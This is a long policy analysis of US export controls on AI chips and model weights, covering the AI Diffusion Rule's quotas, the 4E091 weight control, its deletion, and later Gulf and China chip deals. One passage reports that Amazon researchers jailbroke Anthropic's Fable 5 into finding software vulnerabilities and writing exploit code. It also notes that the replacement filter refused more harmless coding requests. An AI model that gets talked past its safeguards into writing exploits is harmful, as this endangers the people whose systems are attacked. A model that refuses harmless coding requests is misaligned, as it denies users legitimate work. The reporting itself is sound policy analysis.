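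A foreign cloud company with universal status would have needed the equivalent of at least 1.43 million H100s worldwide to host the whole project in Brazil without exceeding its 7% limit. Several smaller providers could have shared the work. The Brazilian company could also have rented computing power from data centres in the United States or another first-tier country. In either case, it could have run AI models for its customers without restriction and trained its own models below the weight-control threshold. The provider would have needed BIS's permission to let it train larger ones.

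The company could also sell itself to an American buyer, because a company whose ultimate parent was headquartered in a first-tier country could apply for universal status.

### Why the quotas were so uneven

BIS kept the country allocation low partly to make validated status attractive. It wrote that the allocations would limit diversion and encourage entities to "meet the conditions" for that status. A university that wanted 500 chips had no reason to apply, but a company that wanted 60,000 had little choice, and BIS cared most about the security of these large buyers.

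The approach grew out of an earlier negotiation. After 2023, companies in the United Arab Emirates needed licences for advanced chips. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) recounts that the Emirati company G42 got access only after months of talks. G42 sold its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. American officials liked the result but could not repeat the process for every company and country. The rule turned much the same bargain into a published list of conditions and the reward for meeting them.

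It is harder to judge whether buyers would have accepted the bargain, because they could have leased out their data centres instead. An owner who has borrowed heavily to build must keep making loan payments while BIS considers the application. CSIS expected many such owners to lease their buildings to American cloud companies that already had universal status. BIS could have been content with that, since companies it had vetted would have owned the chips. But the second-tier company would have become a landlord or a customer, and fewer local firms would have had a reason to develop the security practices that the quotas were meant to encourage.

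### Counting the chips

All of this depended on BIS knowing how many chips each company and country had. For ordinary licences, it planned to add up the TPP it had approved and publish running totals. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) included a dashboard for these totals, dated 15 January. According to the document, chips a company bought under licences would count against the host country's allocation, but once the company gained national status, its new purchases would count against its own quota.

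The method for counting chips against the quotas had unresolved problems. BIS defined the allocation as a limit on chips installed in a country, but measured it by chips licensed. A company that got a licence for 10,000 chips and then bought only 6,000 would apparently have used up quota for 4,000 that never arrived. In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that it would total the licences for each calendar year, which might suggest that the count restarted every January, but under the regulation itself the total runs continuously from 2025. BIS also gave two starting dates, 1 January on its website and 13 January in the rule. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, warned that ambiguities in how BIS would calculate the country and company quotas could make the rule hard to implement.

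Checks on small orders relied largely on the buyer's own statements about its purchases and ownership, but BIS required validated companies to report the quantity and type of chips at each site. Applicants for national status also had to show that they could prove the chips were still in the approved country. The regulation suggests doing this by timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds of a server's request must be within about 200 kilometres of that server.

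The Carnegie Endowment considered much of the rule's reasoning sound but thought it would need competent administration to avoid long delays. CSIS wanted BIS to replace periodic paperwork with automated, real-time tracking of chips' locations. Tracking would also have helped prevent abuse of the quotas. A chip stopped counting against a quota once its owner lost, damaged, moved or sold it. This was fair to honest companies whose equipment broke, but a company that smuggled 1,000 chips to China and reported them as destroyed could have ordered 1,000 more, unless an inspection exposed the false report.

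## Export controls on AI model weights

The chip quotas would have limited who could train a frontier model, but they would have done little to stop someone who bought or stole a finished model from using it, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. BIS therefore used the AI Diffusion Rule to add model weights to the Commerce Control List under a new entry, 4E091. This was the part of the rule most like the missile regime's Category I, because exports of weights above a technical threshold would have faced a presumption of denial in most of the world.

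### What 4E091 covered

The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS counted the operations used in fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task), but not those used to collect and select the data.

BIS saw no point in a lower threshold, because the weights of smaller models were already on computers worldwide and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts also agreed that the next generation of models, trained with 10^26 operations, would make it significantly easier to threaten national security. This was a forecast, and BIS gave no evidence that the danger would rise sharply at that threshold.

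BIS gave two reasons for a presumption of denial. The first was that a single leak could do extreme and lasting harm, because a terrorist group that got the weights might have the model's full abilities permanently. The second was that weights are so easy to copy that leaks are hard to prevent or contain. A government that traces a diverted missile can try to recover it, but if it traces leaked weights, other copies may remain.

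BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that the presumption of denial would apply to "every license application" for these weights. The review policy it adopted was milder, with a presumption of approval for the favoured countries and of denial for the rest.

Many transfers would not have needed a licence application. A licence exception would have let exporters send weights to companies headquartered in first-tier countries, including their sites in second-tier ones, if the recipient met certain security conditions. An American cloud company could have kept a copy of a model in its own data centre in Singapore, but a Singaporean bank that wanted the same model on its own servers would have needed a licence and would probably not have got one.

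BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign developers produced on chips subject to American export controls. A French company that trained a large model in France on Nvidia chips would have needed BIS's permission to sell a copy to a Brazilian firm.

Training inside the United States created another gap. The American subsidiary of an Indian company could rent chips from an American cloud provider, train a model without exporting anything, and then send the weights to its parent. BIS told cloud providers to treat such a job as a warning sign and to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

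BIS was more lenient about foreign staff. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. BIS exempted people who worked for companies headquartered in first-tier countries, so an Indian engineer at a Californian developer could have worked with the weights without a licence.

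### The exclusions and the rising floor

BIS did not control published weights, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. It argued that small firms and independent researchers benefit from downloadable models, and that outsiders can study them for risks. It also knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged the best published models weaker than the best closed ones. Oddly, a developer that could not sell its weights to the Singaporean bank could still have posted them online for everyone, including the bank and the Chinese army. BIS accepted this "for now", but its case depended partly on published models remaining weaker than closed ones.

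Two further exclusions depended on how good the published models were. Let N be the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. BIS excluded any closed model trained with fewer than N operations, since nobody would bother to steal a model when they could download a better one. It also let companies train a published model further, up to a limit, without bringing it under the control. In effect:

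Control threshold = the larger of 10^26 and N

Limit on further training = the larger of 2 × 10^25 and N / 4

| If N is | 4E091 covers closed models trained with at least | A company may train a published model further by up to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

Once N passed 10^26, the threshold would have risen without a new regulation. With supercomputers, officials had to announce every increase, and for a time Congress made them wait 180 days. For weights, the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, and the Energy Department would have used common benchmarks to assess the best published model. Exporters could then have classified their own models. The rising threshold would have kept the control from covering models that were already easy to match, but it would also have let a Chinese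 developer loosen American controls by publishing a stronger model.

The rule is ambiguous, so the floor's level in 2026 would have depended on how it was read. BIS's introduction exempts closed models that are "less powerful" than the best published one, while the entry itself compares numbers of training operations. The two tests give different results when a developer trains a strong model with relatively few operations.

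Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2025, shows the difference. According to Moonshot, the model uses 32 billion parameters at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24

That is about 3 percent of the threshold. In 2026 Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3, which *The Wrong Lever*, a Substack essay by adakonig, describes as "billed as a rival to the Western frontier". Even if K3 took 30 times as much computing power as K2, N would still be below 10^26. Under a literal reading, the entry would therefore probably have had the same floor in 2026 as in January 2025. If officials had compared capabilities instead, the floor would have risen close to the frontier, leaving only the strongest closed models under control.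 Comparing capabilities fits BIS's reasoning better, because a thief cares about what a model can do, not how much computing power it took to train.

### Using a model without holding its weights

BIS placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The Singaporean bank could have used the model this way without obtaining the weights. The developer could watch for misuse, keep its safeguards in place and close the bank's account, none of which it could do after handing over the weights.

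The weakness in this approach is that controlling the weights does not prevent distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy may well be worse than the original. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Anthropic, an American AI developer, has often warned that foreign laboratories such as China's DeepSeek distill its models.

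### The order of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department restricted access itself for the first time in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The think tank CEPA reports that the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

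Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to two of its models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, but not lawful permanent residents. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it took both models offline for everyone, including Americans.

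Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department does not have to publish a rule or invite comments before sending one. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

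The government gave its reasons mostly through officials' remarks. Anthropic said the letter did not specify the security concern, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

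Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. When it tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it tested only what was in Amazon's report, so the tests can't rule out a broader jailbreak that would expose more dangerous abilities. But if a Chinese model could find the same flaws, cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from them.

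Lutnick loosened the order in two steps. On 26 June he exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards than Fable 5, because the government knew who would be using it. On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

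*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use. In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments.

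None of these undertakings restricted use by foreigners. The government's complaint was about safeguards, and it settled the complaint with promises about safeguards and testing. Export law, which works by restricting foreigners, was probably the fastest tool available.

### Whether access is an export

The department cited two legal provisions. One, in the 2018 export control statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department used these provisions to require a licence for every foreign person, including Fable 5 users with no evident connection to military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent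 for using them this way.

The accountant also probably would not have received an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS treated remote use of software as outside its controls as long as no technology or source code was transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

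The government could answer that distillation turns access into a slow transfer of the model. Harvard Law Review counters that an engineer can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from its compiled version, yet giving the compiled version to a foreign national in the United States does not count as a deemed export. Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use controlled hacking tools. That might justify blocking particular answers, but the department's licence requirement covered whole models.

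The legal case for controlling weights is stronger, and Rozenshtein calls them "the cleanest fit" for export controls. However, API customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would not have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the flaw.

In June 2026, 4E091, the control on AI model weights, was still in the export regulations, although BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule 13 months earlier. The control would not have helped the department, because it did not restrict API access and it exempted the foreign staff of American companies.

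Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. The government lifted the requirement a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

### A published threshold and an order naming a model

A developer sets a computing budget before it starts training, so under 4E091 it would have known months ahead whether its weights were likely to need a licence. It was uncertain whether the exclusion for models no better than the published ones would apply, but that exclusion could only have removed a licence requirement. Anthropic, by contrast, went through a government review before releasing Fable 5, yet three days after launch it lost the right to offer the model to foreigners.

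Other developers could not easily tell from the case what would trigger the next order. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called this an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding approvals, as PYMNTS reports.

An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised a testing framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether developers could share models with other governments. Both sources consider the result a licensing system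 in practice. Lutnick's words support this view. When he lifted the order, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The letter took effect within hours and ended 18 days later, whereas BIS worked on the AI Diffusion Rule for about a year and left it in the regulations for 22 months. Acting this quickly is useful when someone discovers a danger after release, as long as the developer still holds the weights. A letter can't recover weights that have already leaked, so a control on weights has to be in place before they leak.

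Neither approach fitted the risk very well. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a threshold based on training operations treats them the same, although their safeguards make them very different to use. This matters less for weights, because anyone who holds them can more easily remove the safeguards. An order naming a model can address a specific ability or flaw, which a count of operations can't. But this order restricted people by nationality, when the concern was a jailbreak that an American criminal could have used just as well.

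A published threshold therefore seems the better way to control weights, with named orders as a stopgap for unforeseen dangers. The two can also be combined. Mayer Brown points out that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them in 0Y521, a temporary class on the control list, so that every developer could see which models were controlled.

### After the deletion of 4E091

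According to Morrison Foerster, the rule of 19 November 2026 removed 4E091 from the control list, along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The United States therefore has no published threshold for model weights. If no other entry covers them, unpublished frontier weights fall into the residual class EAR99, and a developer could send them to most buyers abroad without a licence. BIS has also lost its specific claim to jurisdiction over weights that foreign companies train on chips under US export controls, because that claim applied only to models in 4E091.

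The government still has several powers over unpublished weights:

- BIS can enforce its prohibitions on dealings with named parties and on uses such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence.
- It can send another is-informed letter, and would have a stronger legal case if it limited the letter to weights.
- It can write a new entry for the control list, or use the temporary class.
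- It can set interim controls under the 2018 statute.

These powers let officials act against a transfer they know about. Under 4E091, the developer would have had to come to them first.

Export controls are harder to apply to published weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings have left the federal government little legal room to regulate them. It is also unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme before that question is settled. Once a developer has published its weights, it cannot control who uses them, so Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, expects export controls to work only at the right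 chokepoints.

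## Objections to the AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

According to the Carnegie Endowment, Nvidia and Oracle had already lobbied hard against the AI Diffusion Rule when the Biden administration announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump took office. Foreign governments then protested too. The critics objected mainly to the chip quotas and the list of favoured countries. Four months after the announcement, the Commerce Department said it would withdraw the rule.

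### Why supporters wanted limits

Supporters feared that without limits, companies would build their largest training clusters wherever electricity was cheap and permits came quickly. CSIS had reservations about the rule but accepted this argument. Demand for computing power was growing too fast for the United States to host all of it, and companies choose sites for profit rather than national security. The weights of a frontier model might then be stored in a less secure data centre in a country with close ties to China.

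Some of the foreign plans were very large. G42 and its data centre business Khazna were planning 5 gigawatts of capacity across the Middle East, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by CSIS. That would power roughly 3.5 million H100s if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Malaysia's capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 megawatts in 2027, and CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of it.

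*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim 2025), a paper for the think tank RAND, explains that the rule used computing power as leverage over how AI spreads. That leverage depends on chips being scarce. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the policy institute IAPS calls computing power a key bottleneck for every major AI company and notes that leaders of DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba had acknowledged the effect of American chip controls on China.

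The rule also had political support. The Carnegie Endowment lists Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, former Trump adviser Matt Pottinger, and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party among the rule's backers.

Their argument justifies limits on the few countries with enough money and electricity for a frontier cluster, but it is much less clear that it justifies them for most of the world. In April 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) recommended keeping small sales easy and keeping something like the caps for countries that could overtake the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Even in the Gulf, the danger was some way off, because builders had not broken ground on most of the largest projects, according to CSIS.

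### Allies in the second tier

The list of favoured countries divided the European Union, with ten member states on it and 17 left off. Most of the 17 were in the second tier, but Cyprus, which the United States lists as arms-embargoed, was on paper in the third tier with China. The European Commission responded the same day with the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, which called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry, warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market".

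In the EU's single market, a company from one member state should be able to operate in the others on equal terms. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a German company could have filled a data centre in Frankfurt with H100s without a licence, but a Polish company building one there would have had to stay within the small-order limit or get BIS's approval. The German company would have faced similar limits in moving its chips to Warsaw. European law could not remove these differences because they came from a US regulation.

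The quotas never took effect and so never stopped chips from moving between EU countries, but they made it harder for the EU to act together. According to *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, 2025), the Commission tried to coordinate a single response and asked to be kept informed of bilateral contacts. But a member state that negotiated a place on the favoured list would have gained an advantage over its neighbours in attracting data centres. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, raised his country's status directly with Vice President Vance that February.

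Polish leaders took their country's ranking as an insult. Gawkowski called the decision "incomprehensible" and said the administration "does not understand that it has a loyal ally", according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). The founder of a Polish AI company said it might be "the greatest allied betrayal since World War II". Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025), which translates these reactions, points out that the United States trusted Poland with its F-35 fighter jets.

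Defenders could reply that the quotas would have made little practical difference to most of these countries for some time:

- Poland was using less than 10 percent of its limit, a deputy minister said in Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries with restricted AI* (2025). He expected no harm to Polish AI that year or the next, but a problem in the long term.
- Switzerland's allocation was equivalent to more than four copies of Alps, its national supercomputer, which according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* has 10,752 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation.
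- In Israel the immediate effect was mostly on the country's reputation, according to Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025).
- India's government was buying about 10,000 chips for its national AI programme. An official quoted in Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India’s AI Mission?* said the rule was "not an immediate crisis".

Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) says that India had several ways to get more than 50,000 chips, and that chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward that limit.

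This answer works well for Poland but less well for India, where private companies had much larger plans than the government. At an April 2025 discussion summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an executive from an American chip company expected India to exceed the cap soon. Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, had announced a 3-gigawatt data centre. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, India's whole allocation would have used about 70 megawatts, and even a validated company's quota for 2027 would have used only about 450 megawatts. Reliance would have had to fill most of the site by leasing it to American cloud companies.

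Generous quotas also don't remove the insult of being placed in a lower tier. CSIS observed that telling a country it may not try is quite different from telling it that it was never likely to win. The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, asked whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow his country down. Small Wars Journal blames poor communication for much of the Polish reaction. Better communication would probably have had a limited effect, because the honest explanation might have been that the United States trusted Poland's export controls less than Spain's.

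### Would buyers have turned to China?

American companies argued that foreign buyers who couldn't get enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. Oracle, the cloud company with large plans in Malaysia, said the rule would hand "most of the global AI and GPU market to our Chinese competitors". Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued that the limits would reduce demand for American chips and encourage other countries to develop computing systems without them. The companies also had money at stake. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia earned more from chip sales abroad than at home.

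Some of the industry's claims were weak. NVIDIA complained that the rule would control technology already in gaming PCs, but the rule largely exempted fast chips that were not meant for data centres.

The Biden administration's reply was that China had few chips to export. CSIS gave these estimates in February 2025:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, by the end of 2025 | 1.8 million Huawei Ascends produced | 14.3 million AI accelerators deployed |
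| Speed of a leading chip, in trillions of operations per second | 280 to 400 (Ascend 910B) | 2,250 (Nvidia Blackwell) |

If all 1.8 million had been 910Bs, their combined speed would have equalled that of at most about 320,000 Blackwells. Some were newer 910Cs, so the real figure would have been higher, but still far below American supply. China also needed these chips at home. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and that Chinese buyers were still smuggling and stockpiling Western ones.

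China's capacity could grow, however. The Rhodium Group cited a newspaper report that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had raised the share of working chips on its Ascend line from 20 to 40 percent in a year, which would double output from the same number of wafers. Huawei depended on Korean memory chips, which the United States had restricted in December 2024, but it had stockpiled them. Defenders were mostly talking about 2025 and the companies about the following years, so both could have been right. BIS could have raised the quotas as Chinese supply grew, much as officials had raised the supercomputer ceilings, though a buyer planning a data centre might not have waited.

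Chinese models were a more immediate alternative than Chinese chips. A week after the rule was announced, DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and charged roughly 4 percent as much for access. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* concluded that a cap of 50,000 chips was no obstacle to building a top model, since DeepSeek had used just over 2,000. Rhodium answered that developers with more chips would adopt the same techniques and build still stronger models. That is probably right about the most advanced models, but having them doesn't help the United States keep customers who would be satisfied with a good free model. CSIS expected the rule to push second-tier countries towards open models, mainly from China.

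Moonshot's Kimi K3 has since made published Chinese models more competitive. There is less evidence that Chinese laboratories can do without foreign chips. Anthropic, which competes with those laboratories, still treated their access to advanced computing power in its 2026 scenarios for 2028 as one of the main factors in how close they would come to the frontier. Events since 2025 cannot show whether the quotas would have driven buyers to Huawei, because the United States never imposed them.

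### Could BIS have run it?

A Commerce Department spokeswoman called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" in May 2025, and said Trump administration officials considered the tiers "unenforceable", according to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper. By CSIS's count, a company seeking universal validated status had to meet 19 requirements. Four federal departments would have reviewed applications for both universal and national status. BIS would also have had to keep a running total of the chips licensed for each second-tier country, of which there were about 120 according to Axios and 150 according to Brookings.

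Supporters could answer that the old system was also slow, since the talks over G42's chips took months. BIS estimated 800 extra submissions, which is only about three per working day if the figure is annual. CSIS thought the simpler licensing might free staff for enforcement.

The number of submissions understates the work involved. A certificate for a small order takes little time to file, but someone has to check whether the buyer secretly shares an owner with other buyers. An application for national status might require an inspection on another continent. Eitan Yudilevich, writing on a Times of Israel blog, thought the need to prepare and hire staff for enforcement was a valid reason to postpone the rule. That need was a better argument for delaying the rule or having fewer quotas than for eliminating quotas.

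### One government's ranking

NVIDIA called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret". American agencies had argued over the rule at length, but Poland's digital affairs ministry said it was never consulted. The Diplomat objected that one government was dividing countries into AI "haves" and "have nots" by their willingness to side with it against China.

The best defence of acting alone is that negotiations take time and give buyers warning. According to Rhodium, the press reported on the memory chip controls six months before they came into force, and Huawei used the time to stockpile. Other governments would also have had little reason to agree to a ranking that put them second. But secrecy gained the administration less with the Diffusion Rule, because companies had 120 days to comply after it was published. The administration could have consulted close allies about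 the criteria without telling them when the rule would come out.

Governments negotiated after they had seen the list. In February 2025, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, for a waiver. Netanyahu later said of removing Israel from the restricted list, "They plan doing it," according to Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*. A senior American official told Axios, "We can't start making exceptions right now." An exception for Israel would have given Poland, Switzerland and India a reason to ask for one too.

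### The announcement of 13 May 2025

CSIS had predicted that the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule because it gave Washington something to bargain with. Instead, on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), it did so because the new requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

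The department repeated the critics' complaint and their term "second-tier", a label that came from commentators. A Commission spokesperson welcomed the decision in nearly the same words as the department, according to Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs*. The department's announcement did not address the supporters' worry about where companies would train frontier models.

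Yudilevich suspected that the timing had more to do with Trump's trip to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both second-tier countries. The administration announced large AI partnerships with both that month, as CNAS (2025) noted in July. In April, CNAS had recommended keeping limits on these two countries in particular.

BIS also issued three guidance documents that day, which Steptoe summarises. In the first, BIS said it would presume that certain Chinese chips, including Huawei Ascends, involved a breach of American export law, so companies using them anywhere in the world risked penalties. In the second, it warned against letting Chinese companies train models on American chips for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The third listed eleven warning signs that a buyer might divert chips. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations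 for Companies* concluded that BIS seemed to have accepted the argument that competitors would fill any gap American companies left. The guidance on Ascends addressed the same worry differently, by making the Chinese alternative riskier to buy.

The withdrawal helped some second-tier countries more than others. A Polish company could again expect to buy H100s without a licence. An Emirati company still needed one under the 2023 controls, and lost the small-order exception and the published route to validated status. CSIS had counted the Emirates among the countries that might benefit from the rule.

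The dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule shows that a friendly government may object strongly to a limit it is nowhere near reaching. How much those objections contributed to the withdrawal is harder to judge, because the rule also faced a new president, determined corporate lobbying and the prospect of deals in the Gulf. The episode doesn't show whether the quotas would have kept frontier training in first-tier countries.

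### Eighteen months on the books

BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule's withdrawal in a press release, which did not repeal the regulation. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* pointed out that BIS had promised to publish a formal rescission and a replacement, but had given no timetable and had not said what the replacement would contain. The rule's text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026.

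During those 18 months, an American company that sent 10,000 H100s to a Polish buyer without a licence would have broken the rule as written. It would have been relying on Kessler's instruction, which BIS could have reversed much more easily than written a new regulation. That was probably enough assurance for a single shipment, but less useful to a company deciding whether to build a data centre that would need new chips for ten years.

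Dariusz Standerski, the Polish deputy minister who had said the quotas would do no immediate harm, raised this problem in January 2025. In remarks that Small Wars Journal translated, he complained that public purchasing was hard to plan because the map ran only to 2027 and a new administration might "arrange the world completely differently". The new administration abandoned the map within four months and removed it from the regulations 18 months later.

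## Chip controls since the withdrawal

After May 2025, American officials continued to grade chip buyers, but mostly through negotiation rather than a published scheme. They agreed on quantities with two Gulf governments, let China apply for a class of faster chips, and drafted and then withdrew a new worldwide licensing rule. In November 2026, BIS replaced the AI Diffusion Rule with a regulation that has a longer list of restricted destinations and no country quotas.

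### Agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were the two countries where CNAS had most wanted to keep limits. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with data centres in the country would get the rest. The White House said the Emirates had promised to strengthen protections against diversion and to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. Nvidia also agreed to supply Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s.

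In November 2025 the Commerce Department issued the first licences for G42 and Humain themselves, for smaller quantities. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements, which the department described only in general terms.

By CSIS's conversion rate, G42's 35,000 GB300s have the computing power of about 135,000 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited a validated company to the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in one country at that date. A company in Qatar, for example, could not look up the terms G42 received and try to meet them.

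### Exceptions for China

Nvidia had designed the H20, a slower chip, to stay below the American thresholds for China. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for it. That summer the government agreed to grant the licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much faster H200, for 25 percent of the revenue.

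In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Texan firm whose Shanghai order faced a presumption of denial in 2025 would have had a better chance after this change. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it moves data to and from its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, is below both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have a TPP of about 36,000, well over the limit.

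The applicant has to certify, among other things, that:

- shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the exports will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for American customers;
- an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test each shipment there, which it may do by sampling;
- the buyer will screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.

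The volume limit rises with the seller's American sales. If Nvidia has shipped 600,000 H200s to customers in the United States, it can seek licences to export up to 300,000 to China. The limit applies to each product separately, so a second qualifying chip would have its own limit.

The government collects its 25 percent through a tariff on imports, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China, and the tariff is due when they enter. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the tariff covers chips in two narrow bands of TPP and memory bandwidth, which include the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H100's memory bandwidth is too low for either band, so by these figures a seller could apply to send H100s to China without incurring the tariff.

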